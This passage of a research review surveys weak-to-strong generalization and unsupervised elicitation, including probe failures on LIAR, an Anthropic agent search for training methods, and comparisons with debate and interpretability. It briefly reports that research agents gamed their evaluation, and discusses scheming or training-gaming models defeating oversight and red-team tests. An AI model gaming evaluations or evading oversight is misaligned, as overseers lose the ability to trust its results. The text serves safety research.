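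They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the models had to judge each statement without reasoning step by step. One group of methods used prompts, either with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with repeated few-shot labelling, in which the model's own answers become its examples. The others were linear probes:

- CCS and the top principal component, which use no labels.
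- Easy-to-hard probes, which learn from correct labels on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.
- A combined probe, which minimizes the CCS loss on the target questions and the labelled loss on the easy ones.
- Ensembles, which add up the scores of many random probes or principal components.

Prompts and probes with correct labels served as upper bounds on performance. The team gave the unsupervised probes some help that developers would lack, by picking the network layer where CCS did best on unmodified mathematics questions and using correct labels to decide which side of a probe meant "true".

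The tests with salient features started with school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a cue that had nothing to do with which was right. The strongest cue was the professor's answer, which cluster normalization had failed to remove. The table shows how far accuracy fell for most methods.

| Added cue | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
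| A professor agrees with one of the solutions | more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has extra or altered punctuation | at most 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | at most 2 points |

Part of the loss from the professor's answer may reflect reasonable trust. The professor is right half the time in this dataset, but the model can't know that. A model that is unsure about a solution should give some weight to an expert who disagrees, and a method that reports the model's beliefs accurately will include the effect of that testimony. The cue is still a fair test of sycophancy, because people often mention what somebody told them when they ask a model about something they can't judge themselves.

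Two other datasets naturally contain competing features. One of them, LIAR, is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of principal components still matched the leaning labels better.

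The pattern was similar for news-site comments. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, the predictions from every method except repeated few-shot labelling matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

Of these experiments, LIAR comes closest to testing a supervisor who judges by something other than the truth. A reader who trusts statements from one political side would produce coherent labels that a model could easily continue. An unsupervised method never sees that reader's labels, but it still picked out political leaning. Another possible explanation is that a model with 8 billion parameters often doesn't know whether a politician's statement is accurate, so the method might have found political leaning because the model had little factual knowledge to find. Repeating the test with a stronger model would show how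 much of the failure comes from this lack of knowledge.

### Training data with mostly one answer

Developers looking for rare misbehaviour will have training data in which nearly everything is harmless. In theory this is a serious problem for contrast pairs, because their normalization relies on "Yes" being right about as often as "No". Suppose a direction in the activations gives +1 to true texts and −1 to false ones. If all the claims are wrong, every "Yes" text scores −1 and every "No" text scores +1. Subtracting each group's average then leaves every text at zero, so the direction no longer separates true texts from false ones.

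A less extreme imbalance weakens the signal. If a share $p$ of the claims is correct, the variance of the difference between the two texts along this direction is

$$16\,p\,(1-p)$$

The variance of the truth feature is 4 with balanced data, 1.44 when one claim in ten is correct, and about 0.16 when one in a hundred is. The top principal component is the direction with the most variance, so in the last case any other feature with a variance above 0.16 would displace the truth.

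Canavan and colleagues found that this happened less consistently than the argument implies. On GSM8K, compared with training on an even mix of right and wrong solutions, CCS and the top principal component did about as well or better when all the solutions were wrong, and significantly worse when all were right. This may be because wrong solutions vary more than right ones in how obviously wrong they look to the model, so more of the truth signal survives the subtraction.

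The more realistic dataset consists of sequences of ten computer commands. Some come from an AI agent doing its assigned task, and others from an agent that also downloads and runs dummy malware. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

| Method and training data | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters |
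|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard probe, which never sees the commands in training | AUROC 0.67 | AUROC 0.87 |
| All other methods, 99% or 100% safe | at most 0.75 | at most 0.75 |

With balanced data, CCS could reach 0.75 on the smaller model, so the easy-to-hard probe is not always best. But on the larger model, a probe that had only learned which number is larger detected malware better than every other method, and it doesn't depend on getting a training mix right. In *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a summary of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance on balanced data to other prominent features, such as answer length.

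The dataset has a flaw that could inflate scores. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognizing the weaker model's style rather than malice.

### Questions with no correct answer

A useful method should also show when the model doesn't know. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and the political claims something in between. If $G$ is the set of scores for mathematics and $P$ the set for politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, their measure of relative confidence is

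$$\frac{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Suppose half the mathematics scores are +1 and half are −1. Relative confidence is 1 if every political claim scores 0, and 0.5 if the political scores are also split this way. If every political claim scores 4, because the method has learned to tell politics from mathematics, relative confidence is 0.11.

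Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method exceeded 0.6 for relative confidence. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 or less means that the scores for political claims vary at least two thirds as much as those for mathematics. These methods therefore treated matters of opinion almost like matters of fact.

The two methods failed in different ways. CCS largely separated the mathematics from the politics. Repeated few-shot labelling marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. A search for coherent labels would be expected to do this when no correct labelling exists, because labels based on political leaning are easy to predict from one another. A reader would see confident verdicts on political questions alongside accurate ones on mathematics, with nothing to tell them apart.

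### Combining many probes, and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was ensembling, because even if the most prominent feature isn't the truth, one of the next hundred might be. They combined 128 or 256 probes, either by majority vote or by weighting each probe by how well it did on the easy number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those comparisons got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

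If most of the probes respond partly to political leaning, taking the majority will produce a combined score that does too. Weighting the probes by easy labels should help more, because a probe for political leaning would do no better than chance on comparisons of numbers. But a probe that responds to both truth and political leaning would do well on numbers, where politics plays no part, and might still follow political leaning on LIAR. Easy labels could not exclude a rule of this kind in the thousand claims either.

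No technique did well on all three challenges. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that followed the facts on LIAR, but they failed on the news-site comments. One ensemble weighted by easy labels did not rank the mathematics solutions especially well in the test with political claims. Giving all the probes equal influence might have stopped a few from dominating, but it lowered accuracy on the problems with the professor's answer. The combined probe only sometimes did better than the methods it was made from.

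The exceptions are hard to use because different methods worked on different datasets. A developer with correct labels could pick the method that works, but would then have little need for it. Without correct labels, the developer would have to know in advance which feature is competing with the truth.

### Failing without anyone noticing

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed. Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where nobody has correct labels, but without those labels nobody can measure its accuracy. Their example is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method tracks some other feature, people may discover the mistake only when it causes serious harm. Good results on the standard version of GSM8K would not reveal this risk, because that version has none of the three problems.

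Other checks that developers could make without labels would also miss the failure on LIAR. The scores were consistent, and different methods would mostly have agreed because almost all of them followed political leaning. Rewording the prompt to ask explicitly for factual accuracy did not change which feature most of them found. Agreement between methods is evidence only if they are likely to fail in different ways, and probes and prompts that draw on the same model's most prominent features are unlikely to do so.

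Developers can plant a misleading cue in the target questions and see whether the method starts to follow it. They don't need correct labels, because they know where they put the cue. If the method follows the cue, they know it is unreliable on those questions. If it doesn't, they learn only that the truth, or some other feature, was more prominent than that particular cue. Punctuation and tense caused small losses compared with the professor's answer, so a good result is more reassuring when the cue is strong.

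Canavan and colleagues also mention rebalancing the training data. A weak classifier, such as the model's answers without any examples, could supply rough labels for choosing an equal number from each class. They point out that the other two problems could spoil this, because the rough labels might follow a salient feature or be overconfident on questions with no answer.

### Methods these tests leave out

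None of the three test beds shows whether the techniques built for weak-to-strong training still work when a misleading feature is planted. Mallen and colleagues tested ways of reading a model that already makes mistakes, but did not try to train it to make fewer. Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes, leaving out finetuning and every weak-to-strong method, including those that reward a student's confidence.

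The nearest evidence is a baseline from Roger and colleagues that finetunes the model on all the measurements, including the tampered ones, which amounts to naive finetuning on labels with systematic errors. On the generated stories, simple baselines like this either failed to separate real successes from fake ones or ranked them in the wrong order. The confidence loss did not yet exist when they ran these experiments.

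Researchers could test the confidence loss on LIAR. They would write a supervisor that labels easy statements correctly and judges hard ones by political leaning, finetune a strong student on those labels with and without the loss, and compare the students on the hard statements where leaning and accuracy disagree. The loss strengthens whichever answer the student favours when the loss's warm-up ends. Most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tried found political leaning first, so the student might well favour it too, and the loss would then reinforce the supervisor's mistake. If the student favoured the facts, this would be the first good evidence that the loss works against a bias that is easy for a model to follow.

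The models in all three studies also had no reason to hide their knowledge, and Canavan and colleagues say their work doesn't address AI systems that deliberately interfere with elicitation. Failures on LIAR occur because the wrong feature happens to be prominent, but a model trying to mislead its overseers could itself make a wrong feature prominent.

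## Automated search for better techniques

People devised the techniques described so far and tested a few versions of each by hand. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this work to AI agents. They asked nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to find training methods that raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task where two researchers had reached 0.23 by tuning earlier techniques.

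### The task and the starting point

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion. The team built three yes-or-no tasks, each with an ordinary test set and another that differs from the training data.

| Task | Training data and ordinary test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
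| Whether a mathematical solution is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Whether a program is right | easier problems from TACO | harder problems from TACO |

The team tried to remove cues that would let a student score well without judging the content. In the code task, for example, right and wrong programs are equally common at every level of difficulty.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: naive finetuning, finetuning on the supervisor's most confident labels, a form of unsupervised elicitation based on the answers the strong model gives without examples, and critic training. Critic training uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge, much as debate does. The best method recovered 23% of the gap on chat preferences. The four did not include the auxiliary confidence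 loss, which had given the best results on OpenAI's language tasks.

The agents started from the researchers' code for these baselines. Each had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. The workspaces contained no correct labels, but an agent could submit its predictions on the test questions to a server any number of times and receive their PGR. The agents developed their methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

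Each agent also began with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, such as self-training. The agents without directions reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The comparison with the human researchers was uneven because they spent their week tuning four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

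### Weighting labels by agreement with a probe

One method, with a PGR of 0.93, begins with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a confident and consistent direction in a model's activations. Here the two texts in a contrast pair are the same two replies in opposite orders. The method works as follows:

1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model and keep the one with the lowest loss.
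2. Decide which side of the probe means "better" by choosing the side that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Give every training example a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number.
4. Draw a new training set in which examples with high weights appear more often, and finetune the strong model on its weak labels for one pass.
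5. Improve the student without labels by an evolution strategy. Make a small random change to its adjustable weights, then the opposite change, score both versions, and move towards the better one. Repeat many times.
6. Do all this from 16 random starting points and combine the answers, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

The score in step 5 comes from 200 unlabelled training examples. Let $p$ be the probability the student gives to the reply shown first being better, and $p'$ the same probability after the replies have changed places. A consistent student has $p = 1 - p'$, and the score for one example is

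$$\big(1 - |p - (1 - p')|\big)\cdot|2p - 1|$$

Suppose the better reply comes first in the original order:

| Student's behaviour | $p$ | $p'$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently prefers the better reply | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Slightly prefers the better reply | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Confidently prefers the worse reply | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

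The score penalizes indecision and a preference for one position, but like the CCS loss, it doesn't measure whether the student's confident answers are correct. A student that always chose the longer reply could get a perfect score. Like the confidence loss, the evolution strategy therefore mainly strengthens what the student has already learned, in this case during step 4.

The agents mostly reused existing techniques. They took the truth signal from unsupervised probing and the idea of keeping only trustworthy labels from confidence filtering. They also rewarded confident answers and averaged several models, as earlier methods had. Their main addition was a useful way to combine CCS with the weak labels. They used the weak labels to determine the sign that CCS leaves open, and used CCS to identify which weak labels to distrust.

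### Estimating where the supervisor goes wrong

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines the label with the base model's own opinion:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompt wordings and both orders. For each prompt, record the margin, which is the log probability of answer A minus that of answer B.
2. Describe each example by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margin varies between prompts, and whether the margins point the same way as the weak label.
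3. Fit a noise model, which uses these features to estimate how often the supervisor would say A when A is better and when B is better.
4. Combine the two sources with Bayes' rule, and soften the result where it is uncertain.
5. Finetune the student on the resulting probabilities, refit the noise model using the student's predictions, and recompute the probabilities. Do this twice.

Step 4 multiplies the two sources:

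$$P(\text{A better} \mid \text{label, margins}) \;\propto\; P(\text{label} \mid \text{A better}) \times P(\text{A better} \mid \text{margins})$$

Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.8 but the supervisor chose B. With invented error rates, the result is:

| Estimated reliability of the supervisor | Chance it says B if A is better | Chance it says B if B is better | Combined probability that A is better |
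|---|---|---|---|
| No better than guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

The method falls back on the base model where the supervisor seems unreliable. It can also reverse a label, whereas confidence filtering can only drop it. It draws on older research on label noise that depends on the input, the base model's answers without training, and repeated relabelling by the student. Relabelling alone made students worse in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. This method keeps the weak labels in the calculation, which may limit how far the student can drift towards its own mistakes.

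Step 3 is the weak point because there are no correct labels to show when the supervisor is wrong. The fit chooses the error rates that make the weak labels most probable, assuming the base model's margins are about right. The method will therefore treat the supervisor as reliable where it usually agrees with the base model, even if both are wrong. One of the features, whether the margins agree with the label, also contains information about the label the noise model has to predict. The noise model could use this feature to explain the labels regardless of which reply is better, and the result would then be close to the base model's own predictions.

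### Filters that favour learnable labels

The other three methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored lower, and they treat learnable labels as good labels. The best of them, Overlap Density (0.75), keeps the half of the training examples that score highest on four measures:

- how well a probe on the strong model's embeddings (its internal summaries of each example) can predict the weak label, when it has not trained on that example
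- how many of the example's nearest neighbours in the embeddings have the same weak label
- how close those neighbours are
- whether the supervisor is moderately sure, at roughly 89%, instead of nearly certain or undecided

The researchers call this one of the more alien ideas, but its second measure resembles the theory that students correct wrong labels using correctly labelled neighbouring examples, and its last measure is a variation on confidence filtering.

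A method with a PGR of 0.68 first trains on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident in, then on all of them at half the learning rate, so that it doesn't discard any data. The last method, with a PGR of 0.62, measures how much the loss on each example falls between the first and last time the student trains on it. It then softens the labels of examples whose loss hardly fell, on the assumption that these are noise.

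That assumption holds for random errors but not for systematic ones. If a supervisor judges hard claims by how expert they sound, and the strong model represents tone, a probe can easily predict those labels, and claims with a similar tone will share them. Overlap Density would keep the resulting systematic errors and discard some of the random ones. The fall in loss would also be large, because the student can learn the pattern.

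### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

The method that reached 0.97 is not among these five case studies. The team tested it and the runner-up on two other tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic reports that the top method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, where it about doubled the human baseline. The runner-up recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in code.

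Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the runner-up's heavy reliance on the strong model's answers without training, which are much less accurate on code than on mathematics. The noise model relies on them too. If the base model were confidently wrong about programs, it would overturn correct labels, and the noise model would wrongly count those labels as supervisor errors.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suggest that the base model's margins on these comparisons were too weak to correct labels. Under Bayes' rule, if the base model gives each reply a probability of 0.5, the combined probability depends only on the supervisor's label, and the method reduces to training on weak labels with some smoothing.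 They had asked the model only for a single-letter answer, and they suspect that letting it reason before choosing would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

According to the full study, this trial tested the noise model, whose PGR on the small models was 0.78. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as a trial of the agents' best method. The trial is therefore evidence that one promising method does not carry over easily, but the best method, with a PGR of 0.97, has not yet been tested this way.

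A later experiment at this scale went better, but it used a different kind of supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. An automated audit judged success, rather than answers from the weaker model, so the result would inherit any consistent blind spot in the audit.

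### How far the 0.97 can be trusted

The agents could query the test set without limit, so it served as a validation set, and the highest score partly reflects luck. Suppose, for illustration, that the supervisor is right on 65% of 2,000 test pairs and the ceiling is 80%. Each percentage point of accuracy then adds 0.07 to PGR, and chance moves a score by about one point. Among 100 equally good methods with independent errors, the best would score about two points, or 0.15 PGR, above its true accuracy. Methods that share a model and training data make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller. Luck could easily explain the difference between 0.93 and 0.97, but not the gap between 0.23 and either score.

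The agents also gamed the evaluation in several ways. The team disqualified the attempts it detected, but the gaming is another reason to treat 0.97 as an upper estimate of how well the method works.

Evidence on whether research agents overfit in this way is mixed. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents improve models on eight datasets while repeatedly consulting the same validation data. They then condensed each agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (pieces of text) and gave it to a fresh agent with no access to that data. The fresh agents largely matched the original results, so the gains were mostly real. But when the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints, and fresh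 agents could not reproduce the advantage.

The weak-to-strong agents worked under conditions between these two. They had no direct access to the labels, but they could make unlimited attempts to raise a single score. The same check would suit their methods. A fresh agent could be given a short description of the 0.97 method and the weak labels, and build the method once without access to the scoring server.

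Methods optimized on a single task may also fail to transfer to others. When Chen and colleagues tested methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, those developed on three to five benchmarks generalized, but those developed on only one did not. The search for weak-to-strong methods used only chat preferences, and its uneven results on code fit that pattern. The figures for mathematics and code may be somewhat high if the researchers chose the settings based on scores on those tasks.

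### What the search would do with a patterned supervisor

The supervisor in this study was a small model whose natural mistakes were probably harder for the student to imitate than a person's. The two best-documented methods could behave differently on the thousand claims, 200 of which the supervisor gets wrong because of their tone.

If the CCS probe finds the truth, it will disagree with the supervisor on exactly the 200 mislabelled claims, and those will almost vanish from the training set. The student then trains on 800 correct labels. As with training on easy claims alone, copying the supervisor fits these labels as well as the truth does, because tone and truth coincide on the remaining hard claims. If the probe instead finds the supervisor's verdict, it will agree with every label, and the method will leave all 200 mistakes in the training set. This could happen, because Canavan and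 colleagues found that unsupervised probes often follow whichever feature is most prominent.

The noise model could do better. If it estimates only that the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the combined probability on a mislabelled claim favours the truth whenever the base model gives the correct answer more than 80% probability. If the features also reveal which claims are hard, the noise model can learn that the supervisor's labels on those claims are no better than guesses, and any probability above 50% is enough. But if tone sways the base model as well as the supervisor, the base model's margins will match the supervisor's labels on the hard claims, and the method will overestimate the supervisor's reliability there.

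The correction comes from the strong model's existing predictions, and the search chose how much weight to give them by checking against correct answers. That weight worked for one pair of models on chat preferences.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, cites the study as an example of agents optimizing a measure that people designed. The researchers expect agents to eventually design such measures themselves, and any flaw in one would then spread to all the research that optimizes it. They also point out that people cannot measure how well a method generalizes to tasks they cannot evaluate. Anthropic hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge less clear-cut research, where this difficulty would arise.

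Arcadia Impact, which runs similar agents on other alignment problems, reports a related difficulty in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In its most successful run, the measure was useless from the start because every method already scored near the top. The agents built harder tests and made progress on those.

No independent group appears to have repeated the weak-to-strong search since April 2026, although Anthropic has released the code, data and baselines. The most useful repetition would use people as the supervisors. The institute's researchers suggest studying tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Non-experts could supply the weak labels, and experts the answers for scoring. Running the existing methods on these labels, without further tuning, would show whether they correct human errors. A new search would then show whether agents can find better methods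 when the errors are easy for the student to learn.

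## How much priority this research deserves beside oversight and interpretability

Experiments with human supervisors would take money and expert time that developers could spend on other ways of overseeing capable models. Scalable oversight methods, such as debate, are meant to improve the labels, whereas elicitation through generalization works with flawed ones. Interpretability researchers study the computation inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers.

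Burns and colleagues, the OpenAI team that started weak-to-strong research, planned to align the first model capable of doing alignment research, then have it work out how to align far more capable systems. They would train that model with human feedback, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong techniques, and check the result with interpretability and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. They describe weak-to-strong generalization and oversight as complementary. Researchers disagree about how much effort each method deserves and which methods would still work if the others failed.

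### Where generalization reaches further than oversight

Scalable oversight usually relies on people being able to split a task into parts or check an answer more easily than they could produce one. Some tasks have neither property. A model might use a faint statistical pattern across thousands of records to predict which patients will get worse, but have no argument that a judge could follow. Debate would then help the judge little, but a student trained on imperfect labels might still give its best prediction.

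Jan Leike, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, makes a similar case in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He would use oversight wherever people can supervise a model's behaviour, and generalization for the rest, which includes tasks where judging the work is as hard as doing it, situations that differ from those in training, and tasks with very few labels.

Generalization research is also easy to start. It needs only two models and a task with known answers, so researchers can run many experiments without recruiting anyone. In the forum post *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization*, Ansh Radhakrishnan points out that the weaker model in an oversight experiment must be able to follow instructions and take part in the procedure, which ruled out a large gap in capability between the two models when he wrote. OpenAI's smallest supervisors, for example,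 could never have judged a debate. Of the two approaches, researchers could therefore test only generalization across a gap as wide as the one they expect between people and future systems.

Another advantage is that PGR ranks methods on a common numerical scale, which made the automated search for better techniques possible. Success could also help with current models. If a GPT-3-level model could supervise GPT-4 well enough to make it follow instructions, developers would need fewer human labels for the models they already have.

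Leike also gives a rough calculation of how far the methods might reach together. He measures the gap between models in orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so a gap of 4 means 10,000 times as much. He guesses that the first model able to automate alignment research will be less than 4 orders of magnitude beyond human level, and divides the gap as follows:

- Naive weak-to-strong training might cover 1.
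- The fact that judging is easier than doing should cover at least 1 or 2.
- Scalable oversight and other techniques would have to cover the remaining 1 or 2.

The second figure has some support. In OpenAI's earlier work on following instructions, hired raters could judge answers from models with about 100 to 1,000 times the compute of models that wrote answers as well as the raters did. But Leike describes the 4 as an educated guess with large error bars, and compute as an imperfect measure of ability. Adding the contributions also assumes that each method corrects errors the others leave. If an answer's tone sways the raters, it will also sway the labels that weak-to-strong training starts from, and the two gains will overlap.

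The field also appears to be small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization. One more researcher would add a lot to a group of that size. But the estimate is hard to interpret because it includes work on scaling laws for oversight.

### Why good results may not justify trust

Leike also raised one of the best-known objections, that applying weak-to-strong generalization to a task nobody can evaluate requires a "leap of faith on generalization", which he says he is not a fan of taking. Developers can collect evidence from tasks with known answers and occasionally run a very expensive check. But a superhuman model should be able to recognize which tasks nobody can check, so a deceptive model would be most likely to start misbehaving on those.

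Testing more checkable questions would not solve this. If a model answers 10,000 of them correctly, that is strong evidence about other questions of the same kind. But a model that treats uncheckable questions differently would get the same score.

The OpenAI plan partly assumes that this danger won't arise. Burns and colleagues list "no deceptive alignment in base models" among their assumptions, meaning that a model fresh from pretraining will be intelligent but have no hidden long-term goals. They also assume that concepts such as honesty come naturally to the model, that the elicited concepts can withstand further optimization, and that moderately superhuman models will exist for long enough to help. They say these assumptions may be false and need testing.

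The assumption about deception has become harder to rely on for finished products. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano writes that current AI systems are fully aware when people are evaluating them, and that recent evidence has made reward-seeking look more likely. Developers could still apply elicitation before any reinforcement learning, as the original experiments did. But much of a model's most valuable ability may come from the later training, and a method that works only on the earlier model would miss it.

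Christiano calls research on shaping generalization a promising set of bets, but his main objection is that they are very correlated. Very capable models might do whatever training rewards, regardless of how developers set up the details. He calls this training-gaming, and if it happens, every method that relies on favourable generalization will fail.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether techniques succeed or fail independently. Suppose developers have ten techniques, each with a 30% chance of working. If the chances are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one works. Now suppose that all ten need the same condition, which has a 60% chance of holding, and that if it holds, each technique independently has a 50% chance of working. Each technique still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 60%, and trying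 a hundred techniques would hardly raise it.

The correlation applies to oversight as well. Christiano expects monitoring and control methods to fail once people with untrusted advice cannot recognize malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI.

That leaves a 70–80% chance that existing methods could work in principle, and in a reply beneath the post Christiano says that developers could push them much harder than they do now. He calls this one of the main arguments against a project like his own. Even on his estimates, there is a good case for putting most staff on existing methods, though a weaker one for adding yet another variation on the same idea.

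### What oversight can offer before the models exist

Debate has theoretical support that weak-to-strong training lacks. In the idealized version proposed in 2018, both debaters play perfectly and the judge can check only short arguments. The judge could still settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. Researchers can also use mathematical analysis to look for flaws in a debate procedure without waiting for superhuman models. Theorems about weak-to-strong training do not guarantee any gain when the student can represent the supervisor's errors.

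Theorists have also found a serious weakness in debate. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many steps, only one of which is wrong, without either debater knowing which. If there are 100 steps and the judge can examine only one, an honest opponent has to guess which one to point to, and will be right 1% of the time. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and they have not solved it in general.

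Radhakrishnan distinguishes two ways to test oversight and elicitation. If models are not scheming, or working against their developers, researchers can test both by hiding the correct answers in some domain, applying each method as well as they can, and comparing the results. If models are scheming, a red team first trains copies of the strong model to undermine the method. The method's designers then have to show that it still works with those copies.

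He finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques would work on scheming models, though he doesn't consider this fatal. A commenter on his post expects that some oversight techniques can pass the red-team test but no weak-to-strong technique can, and concludes that oversight is the more reliable response to deliberate subversion.

The test may be too harsh on methods that read a model's activations. The red team has to alter those activations directly to have any effect, and a real scheming model probably couldn't control its own internals so precisely. Failing the test is therefore a warning about such a method, but not proof that it is useless. This argument doesn't apply to techniques that only change the loss, because a model could defeat those by answering differently on questions that nobody can check.

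Radhakrishnan also suggests postponing much of the problem by training on hard domains that people can judge well, such as designing secure cryptography, and hoping that the behaviour carries over to alignment research. Cryptography may be as difficult as alignment research, and people may judge it better only because they have worked on it for longer.

This still relies on generalization, but across subjects instead of levels of difficulty, which he thinks is probably easier. It would also allow tests on the models developers plan to use. The labels could be good enough to remove most of the supervisor's systematic errors. But a scheming model could probably tell cryptography from alignment research and behave well only on the first.

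### Interpretability after ELK

Interpretability could provide a check that doesn't depend on the supervisor's labels. In the example of the thousand claims, it might show whether a student is detecting claims that are true or claims that sound expert. Today's probes can't reliably distinguish the two, because they often find whichever feature is most prominent.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the ELK problem, now pursues a more ambitious form of interpretability. Christiano returned as its executive director in 2026 to work on mechanistic explanations, which would predict a network's behaviour by analysing its computation. An ARC researcher describes the current plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*:

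1. Watch training, and record each piece of structure as it appears in the model.
2. Use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour.
3. Estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, including in ways that have never appeared in tests.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

The estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The researcher illustrates this with the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. Each scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, ordinary sampling estimates the average as 40 divided by 1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic method starts by presuming that the scores are balanced and unrelated to one another. It adjusts only for the numbers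 already checked, and gives 40 divided by $2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

Every test of weak-to-strong generalization treats accuracy on questions with known answers as evidence of accuracy on questions without them. A working mechanistic estimator would remove the need for that inference.

ARC is far from having one. One of its best results is an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does, when averaged over random settings of the weights. Trained models and real data are harder, and the researcher says ARC has spent very little time on real data. An earlier overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), reported that ARC's method for estimating rare outputs of small language models beat simple sampling but did not beat searching for inputs that trigger them.

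The part of the programme closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would identify answers that look good for the wrong reasons. ARC has mostly set it aside for now, and the researcher doubts that anyone there can yet explain how it would work. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its staff's work obsolete. He argues that ARC's work is worth funding because it could succeed in cases where the other approaches all fail.

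### What each can do for the others

Leike proposes several ways to combine oversight with weak-to-strong training. People could use AI critiques to compare a model's answers, and a strong reward model could then learn from those comparisons with the best weak-to-strong technique. Human judgements of debates could also train a strong model to judge new debates. Radhakrishnan proposes letting raters read critiques and record how confident they are, then training the reward model either only on their confident choices or with a loss that rewards the model's own confidence. Each proposal uses oversight to remove some errors and elicitation to resist the rest, which helps most if the remaining errors have no pattern.

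Leike would also use weak-to-strong generalization for validation. Developers would train their main model with scalable oversight, then have a separately trained weak-to-strong reward model score its behaviour. They wouldn't have to trust the reward model completely, because a low score would only prompt further investigation. Agreement between the two models would be weaker evidence, because if the same raters labelled the data for both, they could pass the same bias to each.

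He presents this as one of several consistency checks, including interpretability and asking the same question in different ways. Passing every check while lying requires more ability than passing one, so a model might be unable to lie successfully if there are enough checks. The argument applies only to models that invent their lies, not to ones that repeat a coherent human misconception.

The most efficient way to combine these methods would probably be to reserve expensive oversight for a few decisive questions, such as hard claims whose tone is a misleading guide to their truth. Elicitation could produce students that give different answers, interpretability could suggest which features those students rely on, and experts or experiments could settle some of the disputed claims. Developers would still need to suspect the right bias, or happen to have a student that doesn't share it.

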